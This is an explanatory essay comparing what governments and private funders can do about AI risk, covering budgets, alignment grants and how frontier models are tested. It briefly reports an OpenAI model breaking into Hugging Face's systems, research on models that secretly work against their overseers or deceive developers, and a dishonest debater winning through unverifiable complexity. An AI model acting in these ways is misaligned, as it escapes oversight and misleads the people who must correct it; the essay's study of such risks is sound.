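# What governments can do about AI risk that private wealth cannot, and what private wealth can fund

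## The mitigations, the funders and the sums involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) can cause harm by accident, through misuse, or by slipping out of human control. A mitigation is any measure meant to make such harm less likely or less severe. The main kinds require different resources. Alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, needs skilled people and computing power. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a tester can make it do. It requires access to the model, often before release, and for some dangers, secret knowledge of weapons. Automated testing uses AI systems to write test cases, run them or grade the results. Legal control means ordering frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to disclose information, admit inspectors or stop work. Agreements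 between states extend such limits across borders. Public defence strengthens what AI systems might damage, for instance by repairing software or watching for new diseases, without changing the systems themselves.

States, rich individuals, foundations and companies all pay for some of this. States do so partly through AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, a small centre in the Commerce Department, was called CAISI until autumn 2026 and is now CAISSI. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* gives the full name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

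A private funder is an individual, foundation or company that pays for mitigations without public authority. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a small grantmaking platform, profiles a dozen others. Some began with one person's fortune; the Survival and Flourishing Fund began with that of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Astralis Foundation pools money from many donors, and Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy people on where to give. Companies contribute in kind as well as in cash. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed to provide British research on the safety and security of AI agents with computing power that it valued at $250 million over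 five years. Manifund does not count what frontier developers spend on the safety of their own models.

### What money can buy and what it cannot stop

Economists call something a public good when nobody can keep others from using it and one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. Suppose that a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost $10 million to develop and, once published, would save each of 100 companies $500,000. Together the companies would gain $50 million, five times the cost. But no company will spend $10 million to save $500,000, and each has reason to wait for another to pay. The method will go undeveloped unless a funder that cares about the total gain pays for it, and either a ministry or a foundation could do so.

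An externality is a cost or benefit that an action imposes on people who had no part in choosing it. Suppose a company expects $20 million in profit from releasing a model, but the release has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs outsiders $5 billion. The expected cost to outsiders is $50 million, so the release leaves the world $30 million worse off on average. The company goes ahead because it still expects to profit. A donor could offer it $20 million not to release the model, but the offer would give every rival a reason to announce a dangerous release of its own, and a company that hoped for more than $20 million would refuse. A state can make the company bear the $50 million expected cost through a tax or a liability law, or it can forbid the release. Its rules also bind companies that would refuse the donor's offer.

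A private funder can pay for a good that is missing, but a company's harmful conduct continues until someone with authority over the company stops it or makes it unprofitable. The rest of the comparison between states and private funders depends on this difference.

Many real cases contain some of each. If a foundation pays for research that cuts the chance of the accident to one in a thousand, the expected cost falls to $5 million and the release now benefits the world by $15 million, but only if the company uses the research. If the safeguard costs the company $1 million and all the benefit goes to outsiders, the company has no financial reason to adopt it unless customers, insurers or courts supply one. Private money can therefore create a safe option and make it cheap, but it has much less influence over whether a company takes that option.

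### Three meanings of "suited to governments"

People who say that a mitigation suits governments may be referring to exclusive power, meaning that only a state can lawfully or practically carry it out, however much a private funder would pay. A state can compel a company to open its records, send inspectors into a data centre against the owner's wishes, ratify a treaty, and decide who may read classified weapons data. A billionaire can pay lawyers to draft the inspection law and scientists to design the instruments, but cannot force the owner to admit inspectors.

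They may mean instead that a state would do the job better than a private funder who could also do it, which is comparative advantage. Protecting a developer's models from foreign spies is a plausible example, since security firms sell such protection but intelligence agencies know more about the attackers. Private funders can also have the advantage, because they can decide quickly. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for an institute of mathematicians working on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Governments also have trouble hiring. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that experts in model testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

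The weakest meaning is that governments happen to pay for the thing now. Current spending reflects past choices, and similar states have chosen very differently. Britain and the United States both run a body that tests frontier models before release, but the British body has had nearly nine times the money, and nothing about model testing explains that gap. Likewise, the fact that foundations paid for most early alignment research does not show that they are the ones who should fund it.

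The effect of a new grant depends partly on who already funds the work, because one funder's spending can lead another to spend less on the same thing, which is called crowding out. If a foundation gives $10 million to a field and a ministry responds by cutting its own grants by $4 million, the field gains only $6 million.

### The sums

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

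Other totals for 2025 measure different things. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion for all causes, including malaria and farm animal welfare, and $157 million for the technical AI safety team alone. Manifund gets $409 million by adding two funds in the public grants database, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly.

The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2025), set UK AISI's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. The institute's website still lists £66 million per financial year. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million as part of a package described in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not state how many years the sum covers.

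The statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 spending bill allots CAISSI "up to" $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. CAISSI received $10 million in each of the two years before. Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when that year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), so the 2026 figure is the latest in law.

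| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the 2026 figure is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Expected commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate; no list of AI resilience grants published by 1 November | Manifund |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Target from a hiring page since withdrawn | Manifund |
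| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Upper limit, across all its causes | Manifund |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Goal for the end of the year | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Expected payments from its main round | Manifund |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected total of its first round | Manifund |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Figure from private communications | Manifund |
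| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Estimate | Manifund |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11M | Extrapolation from grants up to 1 November | Manifund |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | Yearly share of €50M over three to seven years | Manifund |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Extrapolation from donations up to 1 November | Manifund |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Estimate that includes its predecessor's remaining money | Manifund |
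| UK AISI | £66M | £60M | Plan of October 2025, before the additional £120M | DSIT |
| CAISSI | $10M | $10M | Fiscal-year funding | FedScoop |

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, UK AISI's budget of £66 million a year is $89 million. The $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August is therefore about as much as UK AISI receives in four years. At CAISSI's rate of funding, the same sum would last 35 years.

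The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Coefficient Giving counts a grant when it commits the money, and many of its grants run for years. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the technology. If August's commitments ran for three years on average, they would come to about $117 million a year, a third more than UK AISI's budget rather than four times as much.

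The two funders also spend their money on different work. Coefficient Giving spends much of its money on research and training in other organisations, while UK AISI tests models and advises ministers. AISI's budget doesn't reflect all of its resources. It lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources, early access to unreleased models, and over 100 technical staff. A private group with £66 million would have to buy computing power at market prices and persuade each developer to give it early access.

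The private rows also can't be reliably added up. They total about $850 million without Coefficient Giving and about $1.85 billion with it, but these totals count some money twice. Coefficient Giving made a general support grant of $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and gives them small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors allocate money together. Several rows also depend on the same few donors. Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. The larger entries below the first row are mostly aims or estimates. As a rough lower bound for private funding, Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025 was about three and a half times the combined budgets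 of UK AISI and CAISSI.

Even the figures for American and British public funding are easy to misstate. At the October exchange rate, the official budgets give UK AISI nearly nine times the American centre's funding for 2025/26, or about eight times using the planned £60 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at "almost six times".

### What states could raise

Small budgets for testing institutes are weak evidence of what a treasury can afford. DSIT's research and development budget for the four years from April 2026 is £58.5 billion. UK AISI's planned £240 million is 0.4 percent of that and the smallest line in the department's published breakdown. The Met Office, the national weather service, gets about six times as much. DSIT describes the £240 million as enough to maintain the institute's current operations. According to an opinion column in Mint, the institute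 is nonetheless the world's best-funded agency for testing frontier models.

The American proportions are similar. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses the testing centre, $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. Of this, $55 million was for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the centre, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year. He told Kratsios at the July hearing that the centre probably needed closer to $100 million, though he had earlier withdrawn an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require. Even $100 million would be a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

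Governments can propose much larger sums when they regard AI as a matter of national power. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Trump administration's defence request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Congress has not enacted the request, and the spending is mostly irrelevant to safety. But the sum is 4,600 times CAISSI's annual funding and about 46 times Coefficient Giving's largest year of giving. Private giving can therefore outgrow the budgets of the testing institutes and still fall far short of what a large state could spend on mitigations if it wanted to.

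### Two opening positions

People disagreed about whether states should want to do this, and how they should spend the money, before most of these sums existed. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose partnership with Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation grew into Coefficient Giving. In early 2023 he listed what major governments could do, but he was nervous about most forms of government involvement at that point. He thought that too little was known about the situations that would matter, and that governments find it harder than companies to drop a rule that has stopped making sense. He also expected governments to think of AI mainly as a race against other countries and to give too little weight to dangers that all countries share.

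So his list begins with restraint: governments should avoid premature action, and in particular should not step up research that makes AI more capable. They should hire and train people who understand the gravest risks, and voters should keep terrible people out of power. His main concrete proposal was intelligence on the state of AI in other countries, which could warn of a real danger or prevent a race based on a false alarm. He also wanted governments to:

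- fund alignment research through bodies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA;
- keep open the option of monitoring and regulating AI later;
- build relationships with leading researchers and companies before a crisis;
- help AI companies protect themselves against theft by determined, well-resourced attackers, and perhaps force them to.

These proposals suit governments for different reasons. Gathering intelligence on other states is almost exclusively a government power. Governments have a comparative advantage in security, and only they can enforce it. They have neither advantage in funding alignment research, which Karnofsky included because the two agencies had large budgets (over $10 billion a year between them) and great influence on what academics study. The budgets remain large. Congressional negotiators settled on $8.8 billion for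 the NSF in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The two agencies now run a joint programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness, with awards of about $1.5 million each.

Karnofsky wrote before either testing institute existed, and his case for waiting relied on how little anyone knew. Somewhat more is known now. At the July hearing, Obernolte could cite a loss of control that had already happened, because OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The worry that rules will remain after the reasons for them have gone is as valid as it was.

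Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, argued in 2024 that governments are bad at managing the risks of both misuse and misalignment, by which he means AI systems acting on their own against human interests. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so he expects governments to neglect it, as he thinks they neglect public debt and climate change. They instead reward military strength and favours to small, well-organised groups. He therefore expects a government that regulates private AI to keep building military AI, which would slow the technology overall but increase the share of its most dangerous uses. He cites nuclear power as a precedent, because states held back the civilian industry while racing one another to build bombs.

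Tabarrok expected successful campaigning to go wrong as well. One of his examples is a 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. His larger example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which the American environmental movement won around 1970 and which, he says, now obstructs wind and solar farms while exempting much oil and gas drilling. He accepts that AI companies impose externalities, but argues that this does not justify government involvement without some reason to think that governments will reliably improve matters.

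Parts of this are open to challenge. A state can restrict private developers heavily or lightly whatever its army is doing, so "more government" can mean different things. Armies also draw on commercial research, so a rule that slows frontier developers may slow military AI too. And governments have sometimes picked people for their concern about catastrophe. For example, the US testing centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. US budgets fit Tabarrok's prediction better than the appointments do, since the administration has asked for $46 billion for its own AI infrastructure while its testing centre receives $10 million. Britain's spending on UK AISI fits less well.

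Tabarrok's argument is strongest against mitigations that a private funder could supply equally well, because a better-run private programme could replace a badly run public one. It is weaker where a company's conduct harms outsiders. No foundation can forbid the $20 million release in the earlier example, so the alternative to an unreliable government is the company's own judgement, subject to whatever pressure comes from customers and courts. To extend his conclusion to such cases, Tabarrok needs the stronger premise that a government with power over releases would use it badly enough to do more harm than the releases themselves. The testing institutes offer little evidence on this because, as Transformer points out, neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart has any direct regulatory power.

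## Paying for alignment research

Studying why an AI system might come to pursue the wrong goals requires no legal authority or secret knowledge, so governments and private funders can both pay for alignment research. Until recently, neither paid for much of it. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Coefficient Giving, under its old name, put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That was a small part of its $168 million for technical safety and related work that year. In July 2025 the British government, together with companies, philanthropists and a Canadian institute, announced a fund of £15 million ($20 million), more than Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder, had spent on alignment the year before. A year later Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution.

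### A private grant, from first conversation to confirmation

Most of Coefficient Giving's grants start with its own research rather than an application, according to Manifund. One grantmaker investigates the people and the plan, and often encourages them to ask for more. Coefficient Giving has shortened these investigations and given more say to the staff who know each case best, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It took 12 days to approve $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is setting up an institute to draw other leading mathematicians into AI safety.

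Resolution's grant is the largest that Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety, and it took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The base is $108 million, including a small budget for Resolution to make its own grants. The remaining $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, rather than on research results.

Resolution's researchers want reasons to trust a training method before anyone uses it on a system more capable than people. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, gave the careers organisation 80,000 Hours an example of what can go wrong. In some proposed methods, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the honest side will usually win. Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, tried this with people arguing about physics problems. She fixed flaws in the rules until she found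 one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. Irving says that nobody has a good solution, and that the same problem could affect any method in which AI systems help to supervise themselves. Resolution hopes to show, by proof or by small experiments, which methods still work despite problems like this.

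Other applicants to private funders wait longer. Coefficient Giving promises a decision within three months for its open calls. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations more than five months later, on 30 September. Its chief executive said the process had caused confusion and delays. For urgent cases, the fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve grants outside the main round. Tsimerman and Irving had records that a grantmaker could check quickly, which presumably helped, so an unknown applicant is unlikely to get an answer in 12 days.

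### The British fund

UK AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 and accepted applications until 10 September. The timetable in its *How to apply* allowed one week for screening. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to develop a full proposal with help from an assigned research sponsor. A panel that excluded the sponsors would score the proposals, and applicants were to hear between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the deadline. That is only a little longer than Resolution waited, even though UK AISI had to compare hundreds of proposals.

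The public money is harder to use once it is awarded. Successful applicants had a week to sign a standard, non-negotiable agreement. The government pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, and makes a single advance payment only in exceptional cases. A new nonprofit with three employees may struggle to cover a month's salaries before the money arrives, though a university can do so easily. When a project ends, UK AISI's staff check whether it has achieved everything agreed.

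UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which staff shortlisted 101. On 27 November, after the planned decision dates, Irving (2025), then UK AISI's chief scientist, appealed for funders on social media. His team considered about 100 of the proposals very promising but was £13–17 million short of the money needed to support them.

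New backers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government, brought the fund to £27 million. OpenAI gave nearly half of the additional £12 million. Early in 2026 UK AISI announced 60 grants, which works out at about £450,000 each. About 40 shortlisted proposals got nothing. Some may have failed the full review on their merits, but Irving's appeal suggests that there wasn't enough money to fund all the good ones.

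The gap was $17–23 million at the October 2026 exchange rate, or 5 to 6.5 percent of Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 15 organisations as backers alongside the institute, and Coefficient Giving isn't one of them. A programme can run out of money however much the field has in total.

OpenAI had a practical reason to give through a government. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* cites UK AISI's working grant process and large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. OpenAI said its money would not influence which proposals were selected. Private funders say they lack people who can judge research, and in this case the government provided them while OpenAI provided the money.

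UK AISI had promised to open a second round in summer 2026. By August it said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it still expected to run further academic grant programmes.

The table compares the two systems on the terms that matter most to researchers.

| | Resolution's grant | The Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | Six weeks from the first conversation | Planned: eight to ten weeks from the deadline |
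| Size | $160M to one organisation | £50,000 to £1M for each of 60 projects |
| Pay | Well above academic and nonprofit norms, but without the equity that frontier developers offer | Salaries within a budget that reviewers must find reasonable |
| Computing power | AI usage and processors, but no large training runs | Cloud and model credits for some projects |
| Who may apply | No open competition | Universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere |
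| If the research fails | The founders expect some lines of work to fail | Payments follow milestone reports |

Resolution's terms are better for a team that already has a plan, a reputation and a funder's attention, but the British fund could find people no grantmaker knew. It funded economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and Stanford physicists working on a more predictable way to train models.

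### Two public alternatives

America's public programme has moved more slowly. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told DARPA to lead research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, working with the NSF and the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, control research looks for ways to limit the damage a model could do even if its goals were wrong, and robustness research aims to keep a model reliable under deliberate attack. DARPA (2026) reports that eight frontier AI companies attended a workshop in January 2026 to help define the research problems. DARPA and the NSF announced the programme, AI Forge, on 1 June.

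NSF and DARPA asked universities to describe their expertise by 22 June, nearly 11 months after the Action Plan (CU Boulder, *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*). This step awards no money. NSF said that a nonprofit would administer the programme, with a launch planned for summer 2026. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) puts individual awards at $750,000 to $3 million. The upper end is about twice the British fund's largest grants and about 2 percent of Resolution's.

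The delay came with a benefit that a foundation would find hard to supply. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) argues that companies neglect many problems important to national security because solving them has no immediate commercial use. The programme is meant to connect university researchers with problems from the intelligence agencies, which a private funder may never hear about. But an intelligence agency mostly needs AI that works reliably on its own tasks. Research to meet that need covers only part of alignment research, and may not include Resolution's questions about systems more capable than people.

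Britain also has the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, according to Transformer, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. The programme aims to describe part of the world, such as an electricity grid, mathematically, and to let an AI system act there only when another system can show that the action keeps the risk below an agreed limit. This guarantee depends on the description being accurate.

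A government can fund research without monthly milestones, as the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) shows. The 2022 Act that created ARIA lets it favour work with a high risk of failure and prevents ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years. Few foundations can promise that their donors will stay interested for that long.

### What grant terms do to research

The best-known evidence on whether funding terms matter comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied scientists with two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, backs people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder, mostly paid for defined projects on shorter cycles and was less forgiving at renewal.

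Howard Hughes picks scientists who are already exceptional, so the economists compared 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees, and measured how each group's output changed over time. Appointment raised the number of articles by 39 percent and the number among the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The appointees also published 35 percent more articles that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they were taking bigger risks.

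The study supports long grants that forgive failure, whoever pays for them. It doesn't show that private funders are better in general, since a government can copy the terms, as Britain did with ARIA. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also gave its scientists generous budgets, which may explain part of the difference. Nor is the study evidence for quick decisions, because the institute chose its scientists slowly and carefully. Coefficient Giving's recent grants offer the same freedom but are usually shorter. Its grant to Redwood Research runs for two years and its grant to Epoch AI for three.

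In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) compared NIH applicants whose scores fell just above and just below the line for funding. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. One likely reason the effect was so small is that many unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. Some of the applicants behind the 40 proposals that the Alignment Project left out may have done the same, in which case filling the gap would have added less research than it seems. An extra grant matters most for proposals with no other possible funder, which probably include the strangest ideas.

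Neither result applies directly to alignment. Biomedical researchers can judge work by where it was published, how often it is cited and eventually how it affects patients. Alignment researchers want to learn about systems that don't yet exist, so a highly cited paper about today's models may be useless to them.

### From UK AISI to Resolution

The people behind the largest private alignment grant had recently been running the British public fund. UK AISI's alignment team had worked with Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how neural networks learn. The two groups thought their approaches filled gaps in each other's work. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that they launched a joint organisation called Sequent in June 2026. It was later renamed Resolution. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from UK AISI. Daniel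 Murfet, who had earlier given up a tenured university post, came from Timaeus with Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that he left UK AISI for family reasons, because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. He said he can do his work in only two places, London and the San Francisco Bay Area. He also said that UK AISI had been less bureaucratic than Google DeepMind when he joined, and only somewhat more so as it grew. He thinks that many safety researchers at AI companies should move into government, where there are fewer of them and each can do more good.

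His reasons explain only his own departure, though, and several colleagues also left. The founders' plans are better evidence of the public system's limits. They plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to spend heavily on AI systems that help with the research. Coefficient Giving's $160 million is about £119 million, nearly twice UK AISI's budget for 2025/26. To give its alignment team that much, the institute would have had to close most of its other work or get a large new sum from the Treasury. No part of the British process for the Alignment Project was designed to provide such a sum in six weeks.

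The founders also thought it would be easier to announce bad news from outside an AI company, and they intend to do so loudly if they find only obstacles. They did not raise the same concern about government, but a civil servant who wanted to tell the public that AI development should slow down would face limits too.

Irving said that at UK AISI he could work with national security officials, influence policy from inside government, and be heard by other governments, none of which he could do at a company. Foreign officials paid more attention to research by independent groups when UK AISI presented it together with its own. A government therefore has reason to employ alignment researchers even if others fund most of the research, because ministers need someone to tell them which results to believe. Irving says UK AISI finds it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior ones. Resolution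 is now recruiting from the same small group of senior researchers.

### Is money still the shortage?

The traditional case for state funding is that governments can spend more and wait longer for results. The British science department's budget of £58.5 billion over four years is several hundred times Resolution's grant. States also pay for the universities where most researchers train. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public research funder, committed £117 million in 2023 to 12 doctoral training centres in AI. Resolution depends on earlier public spending of this kind and does not replace it. It does not plan to hire people who still need much supervision, and its founders admit that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer mentors for beginners.

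Public research funding can stall. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then let it stagnate. Laboratories that had hired during the increase had to compete for money that no longer grew, and a smaller share of applications won funding. The Alignment Project has so far had one funding round. Long-term funding is also less useful if advanced AI arrives soon. A student who begins a doctorate in 2026 will finish around 2030. Irving thinks AI far more capable than people will most likely arrive in two or three years, although he accepts that it could take ten. If it takes two or three, doctoral funding will mostly come too late, but if it takes ten, spending everything on today's senior researchers will leave the field short of new ones.

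Private funders now say they lack people rather than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. According to Manifund, 43 of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking staff work on AI teams. If they commit $1 billion this year, they will each handle an average of about $23 million. The OpenAI Foundation has three publicly named staff in its AI resilience programme. It said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November.

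When researchers are scarce, more funding can raise their pay without producing much more research. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who cost $200,000 each, and funders double its budget from $200 million to $400 million. If the extra money attracts only 200 newcomers, the average cost rises to about $333,000, and the field gets 20 percent more work for twice the money. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) used American wage data to show that federal research spending pushed up scientists' pay. He calculated that ignoring this effect made research policy look 30 to 50 percent more effective than it was.

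Newcomers may also be expensive to attract. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) studied NIH funding for chosen topics and found that it took a substantial amount of expected funding to move biomedical researchers even a short distance from their usual subject. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to turn mathematicians into alignment researchers, although some may switch for less money if they believe the problem is urgent.

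The 800 applications to the Alignment Project suggest that money still matters. Hundreds of academics were willing to work on alignment for grants of at most £1 million, and UK AISI's own experts wanted to fund more of them than they could. People who can lead an organisation of 50 seem to be scarce, as do people who can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Resolution's founders say much the same about founding teams. A government could therefore help by paying for a second and third round of small academic grants, using reviewers it already has. Spending another $160 million on a rival to Resolution would mostly raise the price of hiring the same few leaders.

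### If AI does more of the research

That advice assumes that people do the research. Resolution is betting that AI systems can soon do much of it. Since late 2025, coding systems have become good enough to run experiments with little help, and AI models have begun to settle open problems in mathematics. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experimental work because a computer can check a proof. He compares the plan with UK AISI's approach when he was there, which was to bring more people into the field.

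If alignment research can be automated, its cost will shift from salaries to computing power, and the amounts could be large. Resolution's founders set out to raise $100–150 million at first and, if automation succeeds, at least ten times as much later. That would be $1 billion or more for one organisation, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to give the whole field this year. A rich state could raise that much more easily than any foundation. A frontier developer would have the least trouble, because it already owns the models and rents or owns the machines.

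Money alone may not get alignment researchers access to the models they need. Researchers using a national supercomputer can run models that anyone may download, but they need a company's agreement to run its private model. Resolution's founders expect developers to withhold their best models from outside groups with weak security, and think a company may sometimes be unable to share a model because others have a say in who gets it. UK AISI already has early access to some unreleased models. As more alignment research depends on the newest models, a government's connections become more valuable to researchers, and a foundation may need a government's help to get its grantees access.

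Automation would make some decisions simpler for private funders. Recruiting 50 good researchers takes years, but a team with access can spend a grant on computing power almost immediately, and one grantmaker can approve the grant. Not every project would need a billion dollars. Irving expects strongly diminishing returns to spending on AI usage within any one line of research, which is a reason to spread the money across several.

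The harder problem is knowing whether the machines' work is any good. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by Irving and his co-authors, describes this difficulty. Companies can automate work on making models more capable because when a model performs badly, someone can easily notice and fix it. An alignment failure may stay hidden until a model is powerful enough to do serious harm. Irving asks listeners to imagine that both kinds of work fail 20 percent of the time. A company that fails to make a better model loses some time and tries again, but one that fails to align a very powerful model might not get another chance.

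Proofs help with part of this, because a computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions. But it cannot confirm that the assumptions describe a real AI system, and choosing the right definitions may be the hardest part of the mathematics. Someone with good judgement has to check the assumptions, and grantmakers, UK AISI and Resolution are all already short of such people. Cheap automated research would give them many more results to check.

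## Testing AI models and running AI safety institutes

Much alignment research can use models that anyone may download. But testing whether the newest model could break into a bank's computers, or would deceive its developer, requires the developer's permission. Money therefore buys less in testing than in research. How much less depends on which part of a test a funder wants to pay for.

### The steps of a test

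A tester first needs access to a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can run those models. UK AISI found that two such open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, do about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A foundation with no contacts in the industry can therefore pay someone to test open models and learn roughly what closed models could do half a year ago.

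Anyone can buy ordinary access to most closed models after their release, but only the developer can give access earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the British and American institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as participants in such work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the abilities and behavior of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Apollo looks for models that secretly work against the people in charge of them. Private groups could therefore see a model early, but only if OpenAI chose them.

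The tester then tries to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, but it may also lack a tool, enough time or a second attempt. A private funder can pay for the engineers and computing power needed to provide the tools, time and extra attempts. Developers also use filters, called classifiers, to block dangerous requests, and funding does not give a tester permission to switch them off. UK AISI can switch them off because developers treat it as a trusted partner. A group that has to leave them on learns what the public can do with the model, which may be much less than what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

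In many hacking tasks, the tester hides a piece of data, called a flag, in a computer system, and a model passes if it retrieves the flag. But the task itself may be faulty. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) points out that the creators of ExploitGym, a set of tasks about exploiting known software flaws, estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into by the intended route. A model that followed the rules could therefore never score 100 percent. A funder can fix much of this by paying experts to attempt every task before a model does.

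Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that results are less accurate when testers evaluate several agents working together instead of a single model, because more things can vary. Funders can pay for research on this problem, which nobody has solved.

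Whether a testing firm can publish its findings usually depends on its contract with the developer. Some of these contracts can bar the firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A firm can refuse such terms, but it may then lose access to the developer's models.

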